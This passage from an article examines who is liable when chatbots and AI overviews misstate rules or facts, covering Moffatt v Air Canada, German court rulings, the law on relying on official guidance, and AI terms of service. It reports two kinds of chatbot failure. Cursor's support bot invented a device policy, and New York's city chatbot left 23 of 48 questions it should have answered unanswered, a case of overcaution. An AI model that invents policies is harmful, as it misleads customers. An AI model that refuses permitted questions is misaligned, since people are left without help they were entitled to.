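Air Canada also tried to rely on its tariff, the contract that governs its fares, but did not produce the relevant part. Rivers therefore did not have to decide whether a contract term could have protected the airline. The decision mentions no disclaimer beside the chatbot, so it also doesn't settle whether Moffatt's reliance would have been reasonable if there had been one.

### Later cases

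The next widely reported mistake, in April 2025, seems to have ended without a court case. A support bot for the AI coding tool Cursor told a developer that each subscription covered only one device. The company had no such policy, and one of its founders publicly corrected the answer. *Courts to Companies*, from the payments news outlet PYMNTS, presents the incident as the next test of companies' liability, but the only ruling it cites is the one in Moffatt. The error did not involve a refund, but a customer who believed it might have paid for a second subscription.

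Two German courts ruled in 2026. The case before the Higher Regional Court of Hamm concerned a chatbot that falsely described two cosmetic doctors as medical specialists. A consumer organisation sued under the law on misleading business practices. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the court held the doctors, who run the company, responsible for the chatbot's statements regardless of the data behind them. It rejected the idea that the chatbot was a third party. Another law firm, CMS, reports that the ruling was not yet final in June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

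The other ruling concerns Google's AI overviews. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich granted an interim injunction to a publisher after an overview wrongly associated the publisher with subscription scams. Vetrugno (2026), in *A German Ruling on AI Overviews*, explains that German courts had long treated search engines as only indirectly liable for the content of their results. The Munich court instead held Google directly liable.

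The court gave three reasons, according to the marketing news site PPC Land: the overviews are in Google's own words, they contain claims that appear in no source, and victims would otherwise have no legal remedy. Google had argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly, but the judges rejected this, the German broadcaster DW reports. Google could have to pay up to €250,000 each time it repeats the claims. It said it would appeal.

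In the two German cases, the publisher sued over false statements about itself, and the consumer organisation sued to stop a misleading claim. Neither case involved a reader who had followed a wrong summary of a rule. An injunction stops a false statement from appearing again but doesn't compensate people who acted on it. The founder who budgeted £13 for a company registration would also be an unlikely claimant, because the overview misstated a fee and damaged nobody's reputation.

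The article *The Bot Gave Away the Store* proposes using the US doctrine of apparent authority, which would suit customers better. Under this doctrine, a company is bound by an agent's actions if the company's own conduct leads a reasonable customer to rely on that agent. A chatbot with the company's branding and an official customer-service role could meet this test. The argument would not help customers who relied on a general chatbot, because such a chatbot does not act for the body behind the rule.

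### When people can rely on official guidance

A company can honour its chatbot's mistake at its own expense, but a tax authority has less freedom to do so because the legislature sets the rules. This is the main reason the law protects people who rely on official statements only in narrow circumstances.

In the UK, a claim of legitimate expectation can succeed only if the official statement was "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification", in the words of a judge in *MFK Underwriting*, a tax case reported in 1990. Taxpayers who ask for an individual ruling must also disclose all the relevant facts. They usually have to apply to the High Court for judicial review, which is expensive. In England and Wales, the deadline for applying is three months at most.

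The Supreme Court applied these principles to a tax booklet in *R (Davies) v HMRC* (2011). The taxpayers had left Britain and relied on the booklet's explanation of when a person stops being resident there for tax purposes. The judges accepted that clear guidance could bind the tax authority, but most of them decided that the booklet, read as a whole, did not support the taxpayers' interpretation.

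A claim by a pensioner who relied on GOV.UK Chat's answer about the heating payment would probably fail for the same reason. The answer opened with a clear no, but the caveat further down and the notice at first use both qualified it. The pensioner's question also left out some of the relevant income. The Government Digital Service runs the assistant, so it isn't certain that a court would treat the answer as a statement by the tax authority.

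In the US, Richmond's case rules out unauthorised payments from public money, but protection against penalties is easier to get. Under section 6404(f) of the tax code, the IRS must cancel a penalty that results from its own incorrect written advice if the taxpayer asked a specific question in writing and gave accurate information. The tax remains due. The provision covers advice from an officer or employee, not from a chatbot. Since 2021, the IRS has also said that it will consider reasonable, good-faith reliance on its published FAQs for some penalties.

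Similarly, under UK law, someone who makes a mistake in a tax return despite taking reasonable care still owes the tax but no penalty for the mistake. A person who read the whole answer, opened the link and kept a copy, as LITRG advises, would have a good argument that they had taken reasonable care.

### Terms that leave the risk with users

People who use a general chatbot also have a contract with its provider, which usually leaves the risk with the user. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examined the terms of 86 AI products, collected between January and May 2025. The table shows how many included some of the clauses that matter most to someone who loses money because of a wrong answer.

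| Effect of the clause | Share of products |
|---|---|
| Excludes or limits warranties | 97.7% |
| Lets only the provider change the terms | 88.4% |
| Rules out negligence claims | 84.9% |
| Fixes where disputes take place | 81.4% |
| Cancels earlier promises and statements | 67.4% |
| Requires arbitration | 54.7% |
| Rules out class actions | 51.2% |

Moffatt won a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Most of these providers have terms that exclude such claims, and US courts increasingly enforce those exclusions. Under Anthropic's terms, for example, use of Claude is "solely at your own risk". A clause that cancels earlier promises could also stop a user from relying on advertisements that described a chatbot as accurate.

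Class actions matter because the losses are often small. Hardly anyone would sue alone over an £87 fee, even if 10,000 people had made the same mistake. Most of the arbitration clauses let users go to a small-claims court, and arbitration clauses and class-action bans are less common in these products than in online contracts generally. But going to court helps little when the terms exclude most possible claims.

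Some of these terms would not be enforceable. Newman and Sawicki point out that the broadest ones, which exclude all liability, are untested. Consumer law can be stricter outside the US, and in the UK an unfair term does not bind a consumer. Companies often keep unenforceable terms, perhaps because the terms discourage people from making claims.

Providers also use their terms to distance themselves from legal and medical advice. Since October 2025, OpenAI's terms have barred people from using its products to provide tailored advice that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is involved. The company did not change how ChatGPT behaves, and the chatbot still drafts contracts on request, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025). Lawyers interviewed for the article largely agreed that the policy is meant to shift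 responsibility to users, but one of them, Oliver Roberts, doubted that anyone knows whether it will work in court. He expects it mainly to hurt people who represent themselves, because they will keep using ChatGPT for legal advice.

### How a disclaimer can work in law but not in practice

A disclaimer can protect a publisher even if it doesn't change what any reader does. The experiments on disclaimers tested whether people checked more or followed fewer wrong answers, whereas courts consider whether the publisher gave adequate notice or the user clicked to agree. US courts generally enforce terms that people accept with a click, even though hardly anybody reads them.

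Moffatt had to show reasonable reliance, and a company with a prominent warning could reply that a reasonable customer would have checked. For an official assistant, the warning counts as a qualification, which weakens a claim of legitimate expectation. A warning therefore reduces readers' rights almost as much when most of them ignore it as when they follow it.

The Munich court's rejection of Google's defence doesn't necessarily contradict this. The publisher never agreed to Google's terms or relied on an overview, so a warning to readers could not have protected it. A reader who saw the warning and acted on the overview anyway would be in a weaker position than the publisher.

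Most test users understood GOV.UK Chat's notice. Under current law, though, understanding it could count against users who act on a wrong answer, because they would have known about the risk.

### Whether publishers should answer for their summaries

The best argument for making publishers pay is that they can prevent errors more cheaply than readers can. The publisher chooses the sources, the model and the order of the answer, and one correction protects everybody who asks the same question later. Readers can check only their own answers, and often lack the skill to do so. A publisher can also spread the cost of errors through insurance, while a pensioner can't buy similar cover against a chatbot's mistakes. PYMNTS reports that insurance from Lloyd's of London has been available since May 2025 for claims against companies whose AI products fail.

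Liability would also give publishers a reason to measure errors. The IRS expanded its chat service without assessing its accuracy, and New York's technology office chose the more flattering way to calculate its score. Both would have been less comfortable doing so if they could be made to pay for wrong answers.

The main argument against liability is the US Supreme Court's concern in Richmond's case that a government paying for its mistakes will give the public less information. In the invented example of 1,000 readers, 80 people follow a wrong summary whether the rule is hard or easy. If each mistake costs £100 and the publisher has to pay, it owes £8,000 in both cases, although the summaries save readers £22,000 overall with the hard rule and cost them £3,000 with the easy one. A publisher that pays for errors but gets no credit for the mistakes it prevents might close a useful assistant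 as readily as a harmful one.

A publisher that is liable for its assistant's errors might also make the assistant refuse more questions. After the bad publicity in 2024, New York appeared to limit what its chatbot would answer, according to The Markup. In a later sample of 48 questions that it should have answered, the chatbot left 23 unanswered, including several on childcare. Bad publicity differs from liability, and the city's software had other faults, but the incentives are similar. A refusal rarely gets a publisher into trouble, but the person who asked still has to work out the rule.

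Compensation can also be unfair to people outside the conversation. If a city had to stand by its chatbot's answer that employers may take workers' tips, the workers would lose the money. If a tax authority had to stand by a wrong answer, people who had asked the assistant would pay less tax than people in the same position who had read the law correctly. And if readers could always recover their losses, they would have less reason to open the link. Brenda Leong, a lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government, thinks people have some responsibility to understand that the machine is not their lawyer.

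These objections apply least to a company that misstates its own policy, because it wrote the rule, can waive it, and is the only one that loses if it does. Moffatt and the Cursor customers were dealing with companies like this, and requiring such a company to honour its chatbot's answer seems reasonable even if the page carries a disclaimer. The case for compensation is weaker when a search engine or general chatbot summarises somebody else's rule, because one company would be liable for mistakes about rules from anywhere in the world. The case is stronger if the company knows about an error and doesn't correct it.

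For public authorities, the best compromise is to collect the tax but waive the penalty, as Blank and Osofsky propose for people who reasonably relied on an official tool. The law then stays the same for everybody, workers and other third parties lose nothing, and the authority gives up only a penalty for a mistake it helped cause. This would not help people who did not claim a benefit or deduction because of a wrong answer. They would need a right to claim late once they discovered the mistake.

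Either remedy depends on proof of what the assistant answered, and asking the same question later can produce a different answer. Moffatt had a screenshot. The Government Digital Service stores GOV.UK Chat's questions and answers for 12 months, according to its transparency record, while users lose access to theirs when they clear a chat. But the British tax authority can normally reopen a person's tax affairs for four years. By the time a user learns of a mistake, there may be no copy of the answer left unless the assistant offers a dated one to download.
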